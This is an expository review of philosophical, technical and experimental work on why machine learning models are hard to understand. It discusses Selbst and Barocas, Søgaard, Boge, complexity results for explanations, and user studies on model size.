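Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why the wolf example is convincing. People recognize snow, they know that snow is not part of being a wolf, and they can tell a story about how the mistake arose, since wolves often live in snowy places. The story doesn't have to be true to be convincing. While writing the article, the two scholars disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and had to look it up. They concluded that the reverse story would have been just as compelling.

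Selbst and Barocas oversimplify when they describe the asthma rule as obviously wrong to anyone with a passing knowledge of the two diseases. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that people with asthma do have less risk, but only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment. Intuition was enough to make people suspect the rule, but judging it required knowing how hospitals had treated these patients, and no description of the model contained that information. The case therefore supports Selbst and Barocas's argument more strongly than their own account of it does.

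Suppose the model had linked skin cancer, rather than asthma, to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor would not know whether to delete the rule or keep it. Selbst and Barocas argue that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined, which is also when intuition helps least. People may throw out a valid rule because it is unfamiliar, or make up an explanation and believe it.

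The newer pneumonia model has such puzzles. Its graph for age shows small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they admit that the second jump may be an accident of the model. The graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 because whoever compiled the records entered normal rates as zero, leaving no data in that range. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the flat stretch for a medical finding.

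Lawyers have proposed rules for patterns that nobody can explain. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees who installed a web browser other than the one that came with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company said this showed that they were informed consumers who made active choices. It would also sound plausible to say that people who tinker with their computers soon get restless and leave. Kim would make it illegal to rely on such a pattern if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can explain it. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich propose a similar rule for a model that picks job applicants by their taste in music. If the employer can't say why taste predicts performance, they would presume that it stands in for membership in a protected group.

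Selbst and Barocas reply that musical taste might instead reflect a third, unmeasured trait. They also point out that computer scientists usually have the opposite default and keep any rule that isn't visibly flawed. Either way, people accept or reject the strange rule by default, without examining it. Selbst and Barocas would rather developers document what they tried and why.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reach a related conclusion by formal argument. They distinguish between knowing what a model will predict, knowing the right answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. An explanation derived from the model can improve the first kind of knowledge, but it can improve the other two only if the person brings some knowledge of the task, because the prediction already uses all the information the model has. In their experiments, which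 do not test the formal result directly, people agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed the cues that intuition relies on. People also agreed more often when an explanation fitted their intuitions, so the intuition that lets them catch a model's errors also makes them easier to persuade.

### Would causal models make more sense?

Selbst and Barocas think critics often confuse whether a rule reflects a cause with whether it makes sense, blaming strange rules on "mere correlation" and asking for models based on causes. What a person does can depend on mood, sleep, food, rational choice and much else, and careful experiments can find causes as surprising as any correlation. If a trial proved that borrowers repay more often when their reminders arrive on blue paper, the lender would know a cause of repayment but still have no sensible explanation for it.

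That much is convincing, but Selbst and Barocas go too far when they add that the only advantage of causal models would be more reliable predictions, because such models would be deterministic. Causes need not be deterministic. Smoking, for example, causes cancer in only some smokers. And in the pneumonia case, a model that separated the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care would have shown that those patients should not be sent home. Caruana and colleagues, who tell readers not to interpret their graphs causally, write that causal analysis would be tremendously useful, though difficult.

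*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a later paper by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), examines explanations that single out a few features, such as telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more in income. Such an explanation assumes that she can raise her income without changing anything else. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, her longer employment counts in her favor, and she may need less than $5,000 more.

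Barocas and colleagues conclude that only a model whose features are part of the causal mechanism can prevent gaming, account for these links and guarantee that the advice is possible to follow, although they doubt that anyone can identify all the constraints in advance. This is a much bigger advantage than the 2018 article attributed to causal models. The two positions are compatible if guiding decisions is treated as a separate purpose from making sense to people, because a causal model can help an applicant decide what to do, or a hospital decide whom to admit, and still seem bizarre to everyone.

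### Do people need the real reasons?

Selbst and Barocas think a readable description is necessary for judging a decision but often isn't enough. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that even an incomplete description often suffices. People justify their own decisions by citing beliefs and aims. A judge can explain a lighter sentence by saying she believes the offender is remorseful, even though her brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Zerilli proposes that an explanation of a model's decision will often be enough if it has roughly this form and also lets people track how the system behaves.

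The second condition is stricter than it sounds. Selbst and Barocas warn that people who hear the reason for one decision tend to assume that it applies to similar cases, even though the model may treat those cases quite differently. An explanation that misleads people in this way fails Zerilli's condition. But a rule can meet both conditions and still make no sense. "The system believes that people at street numbers ending in 7 tend to default" has the right form and predicts the system's behavior perfectly, but no refused applicant would accept it as a justification. Zerilli's proposal therefore addresses inscrutability but not nonintuitiveness.

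Another objection, published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, is that people can't act on explanations that don't give the actual reason. If a date is late to the cinema and gives only a plausible excuse, the person waiting doesn't know whether to leave, buy a ticket for a later show or get the snacks. Sarkar, by contrast, argues that models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect. That may be true of film recommendations, but the asthma rule shows that an incorrect model could do serious harm in a hospital.

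*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) criticizes researchers who promote an explanation method by showing that it highlights the parts of a picture that people look at. An explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons, and a method designed to look convincing may produce a justification instead of an explanation. If LIME had highlighted the husky's face instead of the snow, the students would have been wrongly reassured. Selbst and Barocas assume that people receive an accurate description and then judge it by intuition, but when a method is designed to look convincing, intuition has already shaped the description.

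*I know it when I see it* (2017) goes further and argues that interpretability is itself an intuitive notion. To understand a model intuitively, people have to visualize it, and every visualization already involves interpretation. Selbst and Barocas lend this some support by admitting that they explain the four properties in terms of intuition, extrapolation and prediction. They use "intuition" both for running a model in one's head and for finding a sensible reason behind it. These are still different abilities, since anyone can run the street-number rule in their head without being able to find a sensible reason behind it, which nobody can. Using one word for both makes the difference easy to miss.

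### Features that training invents

In all these examples, the variables are familiar things such as income, asthma and street numbers. In footnote 68 of their article, Selbst and Barocas acknowledge that models can also be hard to understand because of their features. A deep-learning system may build features that have no equivalent in human thinking, so nobody can describe them. Selbst and Barocas count this as a kind of inscrutability but set it aside as a slightly lesser concern, because models used to allocate important opportunities such as credit mostly use features that experts made by hand, such as length of employment.

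This puts Burrell's digit recognizer in an odd place. Its nameless features are a case of mismatch, but Selbst and Barocas's scheme puts them under complexity. Consider a credit rule with only two inputs:

score = 3A − 2B

Here A and B are numbers that a neural network produces after reading the applicant's bank statements. The rule is linear, monotonic, continuous and two-dimensional. Given A = 4 and B = 5, anyone can work out that the score is 2, so the rule isn't inscrutable by the definition in the main text. But no one can say whether it is sensible, because no one knows what A measures. The rule doesn't quite fit the definition of nonintuitive either, which covers cases where a reader can identify the relationship and only lacks a story to explain it. Mismatch falls partly under each heading, so Selbst and Barocas's distinction isn't quite the same as the one between size and mismatch.

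Selbst and Barocas's reason for setting such features aside fairly described credit scoring at the time, but it was never true of machine learning in general. They suspected that the credit laws had kept lenders to simple models and familiar variables. Their reason also doesn't cover their own wolf example, in which the classifier's inputs came from an early layer of Google's Inception network. The students never learned what those inputs were. Instead, LIME showed them which patches of the photograph mattered, and they recognized snow in the patches. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME this way because some features are, in their words, "nonsensical to humans". They give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language systems use to represent words.

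The method worked because the classifier's features happened to respond to something people have a name for. If the classifier had relied on a faint texture spread across the whole picture, the students could have seen from the highlighted patches where it was responding, but not what it was responding to. The same difficulty would arise if a lender had a language model read each application and then fed the results into a ten-line scorecard. The lender could publish all ten simple lines, but they would still depend on features the network had learned. Setting learned features aside, as footnote 68 does, works only where people chose every input. In image models, chatbots and short formulas that depend on them, learned features are the main problem.

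## Philosophical arguments about which property makes a model opaque

Selbst and Barocas count learned features that have no names as a lesser source of opacity. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2024 that such features do not make a model opaque by themselves, and that people cannot follow a trained network because it is too large.

He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model has *inference-opacity* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for an input, and *training-opacity* if they can't say how the training data produced its parameters. A doctor can give either kind of explanation for a cancer diagnosis. She can point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumor, or say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

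### Søgaard's test

Søgaard tests whether a property makes models opaque by adding it to a model that people agree is transparent. If the model turns opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing one property at a time from an opaque model fails as a test, because the model can stay opaque even if the removed property contributed to its opacity. Søgaard compares such a model to a book that is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences would leave the book hard to read, even though they were part of the problem.

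He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers. One tree tests an object's color and shape, then outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds by a separate factor for each piece of evidence. If "refund" occurs in 30 percent of spam and 5 percent of other email, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by six, whatever other words the email contains. Both percentages are calculated by counting training emails.

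Søgaard tests five properties that other writers have blamed for the opacity of neural networks:

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters. | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It calculates with values on a scale instead of discrete symbols. | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output does not change at a steady rate with its input. | No | No |
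| Instrumentality | Its parameters have no defined meaning. | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another. | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

Søgaard tests whether size makes a model opaque by imagining a naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters or more. He disagrees with the many researchers who would call it transparent because a person can read its parameters one at a time. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain the verdict by saying that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, they eventually contain more such words than anyone can keep in mind. Often no small group of words decides the verdict, so an explanation that cited only a few would be wrong. Size does not produce training-opacity, however, because each parameter still comes from a simple count.

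Zerilli would call this classifier, like other large linear models, *intelligible* but not *fathomable*. A model is intelligible if a person can at least inspect it part by part, and "fathomable" means the same as Lipton's "simulatable". A deep network is neither. It is only *tractable*, meaning that someone could write out its calculations exactly, which is true of every technical system. "Intelligible" describes the film review classifier better than simply "opaque", because someone who learns how much the word "dull" counted against a film has learned something true about the model, even if thousands of other words also counted.

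Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity, but Søgaard makes the good objection that something nonlinear can still be easy to follow. Suppose a small model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and an extra rule reports "confident" when the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is nonlinear but easy to follow. Zerilli's own table also counts random forests as intelligible, though they combine many decision trees and are not linear. A better criterion would be whether people can read the parts separately. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) distinguishes this property, additivity, from linearity, since the parts of a sum can be curves. Räz also holds that any kind of model becomes less interpretable as the number of inputs grows. This supports a gradual version of Søgaard's claim, though with a different measure of size.

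Continuity is easier to rule out. Naive Bayes classifiers calculate with probabilities, and a decision tree can ask whether someone is more than six feet tall without confusing anybody. As for nonlinearity, decision trees already have it, and Søgaard compares the threshold functions inside many networks to simple tax systems. He also chains two threshold steps together:

If x is above 30, f = 3x + 4. Otherwise, f = x.

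If f is above 15, g = 4f + 3. Otherwise, g = x.

When x is 10, it is below both thresholds and g is 10. When x is 20, f is also 20, which is above 15, so g is 83. When x is 40, f is 124 and g is 499. With a little algebra, a reader can work out that the function returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. The output jumps from 15 to about 63 as x passes 15, but the function is still easy to understand. Søgaard accepts that people could not understand a long enough chain, but he attributes that to size.

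### Is every small model readable?

Søgaard found no examples in the literature of small models that are inference-opaque, so he hypothesizes that none exist. He admits he has no proof.

One possible counterexample is the logistic map, which biologists use to model how a population changes from one generation to the next. In one version, the next value of x is 4x(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1. Stein and Raidl (2026) report in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that ten rounds of this calculation turn 0.51 into 0.53049 and 0.52 into 0.99577. Suppose a lender converted each applicant's income to a number between 0 and 1, ran it through ten rounds, and approved everyone who ended above 0.7. The lender would approve the applicant at 0.52 but refuse the one at 0.51. The approved incomes would form 512 separate bands, with refusals in between.

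This model has one input and two parameters, 4 and 0.7. Anyone with a calculator can check a decision in a few minutes, and a mathematician can explain in general terms why similar incomes end up far apart. But nobody could tell from the formula why 0.52 succeeds without repeating the calculation. Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters. He could reply that the ten rounds or the 512 bands make this model large, but he would then be measuring size by the length of the calculation or of the explanation instead. Training would rarely produce such a rule, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary networks, but it does count against the hypothesis as he states it.

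The hypothesis also needs a definition of "small", but Søgaard gives no number. Burrell's digit recognizer has 1,850 weights, tiny by current standards, but its hidden nodes are still puzzling. If Søgaard calls it large because nobody can follow it, "no small model is opaque" becomes true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. If he instead sets a limit in advance, say 2,000 parameters, the digit recognizer is a counterexample, and so perhaps is a small network that turned out to add numbers using trigonometry.

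### Mass, density and features without names

Instrumentality is the property closest to mismatch. Søgaard treats a hidden neuron as a compound variable, like mass, which is volume times density. Physicists use mass as a shorthand when they calculate momentum, and a small decision tree stays readable if one of its questions is about an object's mass. Søgaard concedes that a compound of very many inputs might be impossible to understand, but says size would again be the reason.

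Søgaard's example is weak because people already have a concept of mass. If the tree instead multiplied an object's volume by the number of letters in its manufacturer's name and checked whether the result was above 200, the arithmetic would be just as short, but nobody could say what the result represented. By choosing mass, Søgaard assumes that the learned feature corresponds to something people recognize, which critics who blame mismatch deny. He adds that researchers usually count clustering methods as transparent, even though the groups they form may have no counterpart in the real world. But that shows only how researchers classify the methods, not that anyone understands the groups.

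Size also cannot explain the opposite case, in which two features are equally large but people understand one better. Imagine two features, each calculated from the same 10,000 pixels by formulas of the same length. One responds to snow and the other to a pattern that has no name. A person can use the word "snow" to predict roughly what the first feature will do with a new photograph, without reading its formula, but would need the formula to predict the second. Since the features are the same size, the difference must come from the first one's match with a human category.

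Much of this dispute depends on Selbst and Barocas's distinction between inscrutability and nonintuitiveness. The tree with the manufacturer's name is nonintuitive but not inscrutable, so Søgaard is right about instrumentality only if opacity means inscrutability. His definition doesn't make clear which he means, but his examples all concern tracing steps.

Even familiar inputs can mislead someone looking for a reason, as with the vaccination weight in the flu model. Suppose a skin thermometer's reading depends on both the patient's fever and the room's temperature, and a second sensor measures the room. The best linear rule for detecting fever subtracts some multiple of the room's temperature from the skin reading. A reader who saw only the weights might conclude that cold rooms cause fevers. Statisticians call an input like the room temperature a suppressor variable, because it helps only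 by canceling a disturbance in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites such variables as a reason that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose, though it accepts that simplicity can make some interpretations easier.

Another objection to Søgaard is that he tests each property alone, while real networks combine them. He replies that other methods are also large, instrumental and incremental, and that people usually consider some of them transparent, such as the online random forest, a collection of decision trees that updates as data arrive. But he rejects the usual opinion that a huge naive Bayes classifier is transparent, so he can't rely on the usual opinion about huge forests. The small forests he also mentions are better evidence, but they can't show what happens when large size and nameless features occur together.

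Whether a model is opaque may also depend on what someone wants to learn from it. Facchini and Termine write in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that vision researchers regard deep networks as more transparent than models made of explicit rules, because networks can show how something like a brain might carry out the task. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease would probably find a decision tree as opaque as a deep network, since neither describes the mechanism. Søgaard's small trees are transparent to people who want to know how the trees work, and his results hold for that purpose.

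### What the network has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep networks are opaque in two independent ways. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes in response to data, and *what-opacity* concerns which patterns in the data it has learned to rely on. Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep learning and can stop scientists from understanding a discovery that a network has helped them make.

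He starts by comparing networks with ordinary scientific models. In the equation for an object bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the object's position and another relates to friction. Scientists can use the same equation for the concentration of a chemical by giving the symbols new meanings. A network's weights usually have no such meanings. Only its inputs and outputs stand for anything, because people decided what those would mean.

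Boge illustrates this with a very small network, and a network of the same kind can replace Søgaard's tree for colors and shapes. Let r be 1 if the object is red and b be 1 if it is a box, with 0 otherwise. One network that works has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, r + b)

h₂ = max(0, r + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

A red cylinder gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. A red box gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0. The same numbers could describe two switches in a circuit, which supports Boge's point that the meaning comes from outside the network. But a reader can see that h₁ counts how many of the two properties the object has, while h₂ indicates whether it has both. People can sometimes supply the missing meanings, so a lack of assigned content does not always make a network opaque.

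Boge's better evidence comes from particle physics. In one study, researchers trained several kinds of model to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. The models received basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle track, and sometimes also quantities that physicists had derived from them, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The derived quantities helped the other models a lot but the deep network only modestly. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the information in those quantities from the basic measurements by itself.

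In another study, physicists tested which quantities a network was using. They reweighted the data so that one quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network did. In one scenario, removing a particle's mass left the network unable to tell the new particle from the background. In another, the network kept some of that ability until they also removed a quantity related to the particles' angles. The physicists learned something about what the network relied on without examining its weights or how they had developed. Other researchers had studied how information moves through a network's layers during training, using patterns of dots that didn't need to represent anything. Boge concludes that how-opacity and what-opacity are independent, because researchers can investigate each without the variables they need for the other.

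That inference is too quick, since a mechanic can measure a car's noise and fuel consumption with different instruments even if a single engine fault causes both. The claim that what-opacity is unique to deep networks is also doubtful, because a linear model could have produced the puzzling finding about employees' web browsers. Deep networks may well produce more such puzzles, since they can derive quantities that people must supply to simpler models.

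Boge's case is strongest for discoveries that nobody expected. The physicists could test for mass and angles because they knew from theory that both might matter. If a network that learned without labels picked out a group of collisions because of some unknown particle, physicists might have no such list of properties to test, and shrinking the network would not supply the missing concept. Boge points out that Michael Faraday and his successors took about two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force.

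A missing concept can make a model hard to understand even when everyone knows the inputs and can follow the steps. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether Humphreys's definition of opacity explains researchers' complaints about machine learning, and argues that it partly does. People do lack knowledge of the relevant steps in some models, but they also have difficulty because they have no informative higher-level descriptions of those models.

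Such a description can make even a very large system predictable. A liter of air contains more than 10²² molecules, far more than the number of parameters in any model, and nobody can follow them individually. Yet a student with a formula for pressure, volume and temperature can predict what will happen when someone heats the container. If size alone made a system opaque, the air would be opaque however good the formula was. Søgaard could answer that the air *is* opaque to someone who inspects it molecule by molecule, but then his result would concern only one way of looking at a system. Only research on actual networks can show whether large ones also have short, accurate descriptions.

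Søgaard's own remedy depends on such descriptions. He recommends approximating a large network with a much smaller model, which he compares to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings*. A half-page summary is easier to take in than a full-page one but leaves out more. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Experiments are needed to show whether people understand the smaller models any better. Kästner and Crook (2024) raise a related worry in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, where they argue that explaining a system piece by piece does not reveal how it works as a whole.

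### Why training resists understanding

On Søgaard's account, training-opacity has a different cause, which is that the result of training depends on the order of the data. Suppose a learner has a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number it receives. If it receives 10 and then 20, the parameter moves to 5 and then to 12.5. If it receives 20 first, the parameter moves to 10 and stays there. Someone who sees only the two numbers and the final parameter can't tell how the numbers produced it without knowing their order. The average of the two numbers, by contrast, is 15 in either order.

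Networks learn in a similar way from batches of data in random order, and developers often don't record that order. Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque. Learning in batches doesn't always make a model training-opaque, because some methods for building decision trees produce the same tree whatever the order. A model's history doesn't affect its inference-opacity. If a random number generator produced, by a very unlikely coincidence, exactly the same weights as months of training, the two networks would be equally easy or hard to read.

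This suggests that developers could solve the problem by saving the starting weights and the order of the data. Stein and Raidl disagree, because researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and code have a complete representation of the process and still do not understand it. They call this *learning opacity*, which covers surprises in how training unfolds as well as the origin of particular weights. To explain it, they treat training as a complex system, like the weather or an ecosystem, and identify three properties that make it hard to understand.

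Training is sensitive to how developers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, changing the range from which these weights were drawn altered the error rate on new data by up to 12 percentage points. They compare this with ImageNet, an image recognition contest, where the winning error rate fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. In another experiment, the same network learned when it started with one set of weights but failed to learn with another.

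Feedback is a further obstacle. Each correction to a weight depends on the current values of the other weights, and then affects the next correction to each of them. In the loan model from the introduction, changing the weight on income alters the prediction for the next borrower, which alters the correction to the weight on debt. Researchers have not found a usable theory of how individual values develop in a model with millions of weights, so they have to generalize from experiments, some of which have failed to replicate.

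Training is also sensitive to the data and their order. Stein and Raidl describe a study in which researchers changed one training image too slightly for people to notice. The resulting network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have predicted by looking at the altered image.

These are good reasons to expect that people will struggle to predict the results of training, but weaker reasons to think that nobody can explain them afterwards. Stein and Raidl mention a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. A tiny push decides which side it rolls down, but anyone who saw the push can explain why the ball rolled that way. Similarly, researchers who have saved a training run can remove one image, train the network again and compare the results. This takes a lot of computation and may not lead to general principles, but it answers some questions about why that network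 learned what it did.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible because removing the three properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. The first claim is hard to accept because they mostly treat understanding as a person's ability to anticipate results without calculating them. The second claim is more cautious and more plausible, but it applies to training, and a network whose training was chaotic could still end up with readable features.

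### How hard it is to compute an explanation

The arguments so far have been about what people can understand. Computer scientists have also studied how much computation it takes to find an explanation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines this for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. One question it considers is how few answers a refused applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

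With a linear rule, it is easy to find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for owning a home, 3 for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a telephone, and approves anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant who has only a telephone needs 5 more points. The largest single gain is 4, so one change is not enough, but the two largest gains add up to 7, so two changes are enough. Even with a thousand questions on the form, a computer would only have to sort the possible gains and add them up, starting with the largest, until they reached the number of points needed.

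This shortcut fails in a network because the effect of one answer can depend on all the others. If the form has 100 questions, there are more than 75 million ways to change exactly five answers. Barceló and colleagues prove that a computer can always solve the problem in *polynomial time* for linear rules and tree-like models, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For neural networks with the common threshold function, the problem is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of changes by running the network again, but no method can find the smallest set quickly in every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

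A network can encode a logic puzzle. Its inputs are the possible answers, its hidden neurons check whether each clue holds, and its output changes only when every clue holds. A fast method for finding changes to the input that reverse the output would therefore also solve any such puzzle quickly.

Barceló and colleagues also ask for the smallest *sufficient reason*, a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision whatever the other answers are. And they ask how many of the possible ways to complete a partly filled-in form would lead to approval. The results do not put the models in a single order:

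| Question | Tree-like models | Linear rules | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Harder than NP-complete, on standard assumptions |
| Number of completed forms that lead to approval | Polynomial time | As hard as for networks | As hard as for linear rules |

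These results complicate the size explanation, because the form of the model determines how fast the difficulty grows with size. A computer can still answer the refused applicant's question for a linear rule with a million inputs, but may not be able to do so in any reasonable time for a much smaller network. Barceló and colleagues also find evidence that some questions are harder to answer for networks with more layers. If a network has only 20 yes-or-no inputs, however, a computer can try all of the roughly one million possible applicants.

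The theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze than the puzzles in the proofs. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and it leaves out mismatch. A computer might quickly find that an applicant's street number was a sufficient reason for refusing her, but that would not help anyone understand why. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that combine many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to models that add up separate contributions.

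### Are people any less opaque?

Zerilli's table classes both humans and deep networks as neither fathomable nor intelligible. Søgaard thinks the comparison favors the networks. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all had bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnea in a new patient with bushy eyebrows, the patient suspects that his eyebrows influenced her and complains to the health board. Mary may sincerely deny it and still be wrong, since people often are about what affects their judgments. She may not even remember the earlier patients. If a network had made the diagnosis, the board could print out every step of the calculation. If it had a complete record of the training data, it could also review every example the network had learned from.

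But Søgaard has argued that people can't understand a large network by reading its calculations, so the printout gives the board access without the understanding it needs. A more useful advantage of networks is that investigators can repeat a decision under controlled conditions. They could remove only the eyebrows from the patient's photograph and see whether the diagnosis changed. They could test Mary similarly with invented cases, but she might remember earlier cases or guess the purpose of the test.

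Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, mentions the charge that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, who are not very good at explaining themselves either. Müller replies that people want a decision-maker to give a justification, not to be completely transparent, and that they demand more justification when the stakes are higher. A court has to give detailed reasons, while someone choosing a restaurant does not. Like Zerilli's judge, Mary can give reasons that people can examine without understanding her brain. The board can ask whether shallow breathing during sleep is evidence of apnea, whether this patient has it, and whether another doctor would reach the same diagnosis from it. If her reasons are sound, the diagnosis is justified even if the eyebrows also influenced her. The board could assess a network's diagnosis the same way only if someone could express the network's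 reasons in terms that doctors use.

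## Experiments on model size: what people can follow, and whether smaller models help

Søgaard argued that a model becomes opaque once it is large enough, but he did not say how large. Researchers can estimate this roughly by counting the mistakes people make with models of different sizes. The most useful experiments change only the size, so that mismatch does not increase with it.

### How many variables people can think about at once

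In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues looked for a limit on how many interacting variables people can handle. They showed people bar graphs of statistical interactions and asked them to fill in the gaps in descriptions of the graphs. "Income helps an applicant more if her debt is low" describes a two-way interaction. If debt changes the effect of income more for homeowners than for renters, the interaction is three-way. People have to keep all the variables in mind at once, because the effect of each depends on the others.

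People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were 30 academics, whose comments on the four-variable problems included "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

This limit applies only to variables that interact. A person can follow a linear rule with twenty inputs by taking them one at a time and keeping a running total. But the introduction's loan network, with a hundred inputs, has nearly four million sets of four inputs that might interact, and four is the most people can handle.

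People get around the limit by treating several variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time, though a driver reads it from a dial as a single quantity. The drawback is that the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took an hour longer.

What counts as one unit also depends on what a person knows. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, mention the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Psychologists still disagree about how many units working memory holds. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a theory that sets the limit at four units with one that sets it at seven. Under either theory, someone with the right concepts can fit more of a model into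 each unit, so the limit does not translate into a fixed number of parameters.

### Apartment prices with two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only two of these facts:

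price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For others, the model used all eight. Some people in each group saw the weights, and the rest saw only the predictions. The two models' predictions for ordinary apartments were the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each looked at twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the predictions best, while people who saw all eight weights did worse than even those who saw no weights.

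This supports the size explanation, but the experiment did not vary size alone. The eight-input model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found this confusing or mistaken it for an error. Like the vaccination weight in the flu model, the negative weight is hard to interpret by itself, so the longer formula was probably also less intuitive.

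Participants reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model than in the hidden model with eight inputs, but they did not follow it any more closely. On average, they would have made better estimates by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is too high because it adds the full $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Anyone who can see the weights can work this out, yet people who saw them gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

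The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and that guessing the model's prediction first had pulled their own estimates toward it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who didn't get the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but the warning essentially eliminated this difference.

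That is good evidence for information overload, but the warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. They had read the weights, noticed the high price per bathroom, and designed the apartments to exploit it. The same formula that hindered lay people working through a list of apartments helped specialists who were looking for a weakness.

The number of inputs may also matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected how well people could tell which model was more accurate.

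### Longer rules, new concepts and more arithmetic

Lage and colleagues tested rule sets about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation was right. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analyzed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long.

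Each additional line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. Naming the concept and defining it on a separate line made people 8 to 13 seconds slower than writing out its conditions every time. People took longer and made more errors on the questions about a change than on predictions.

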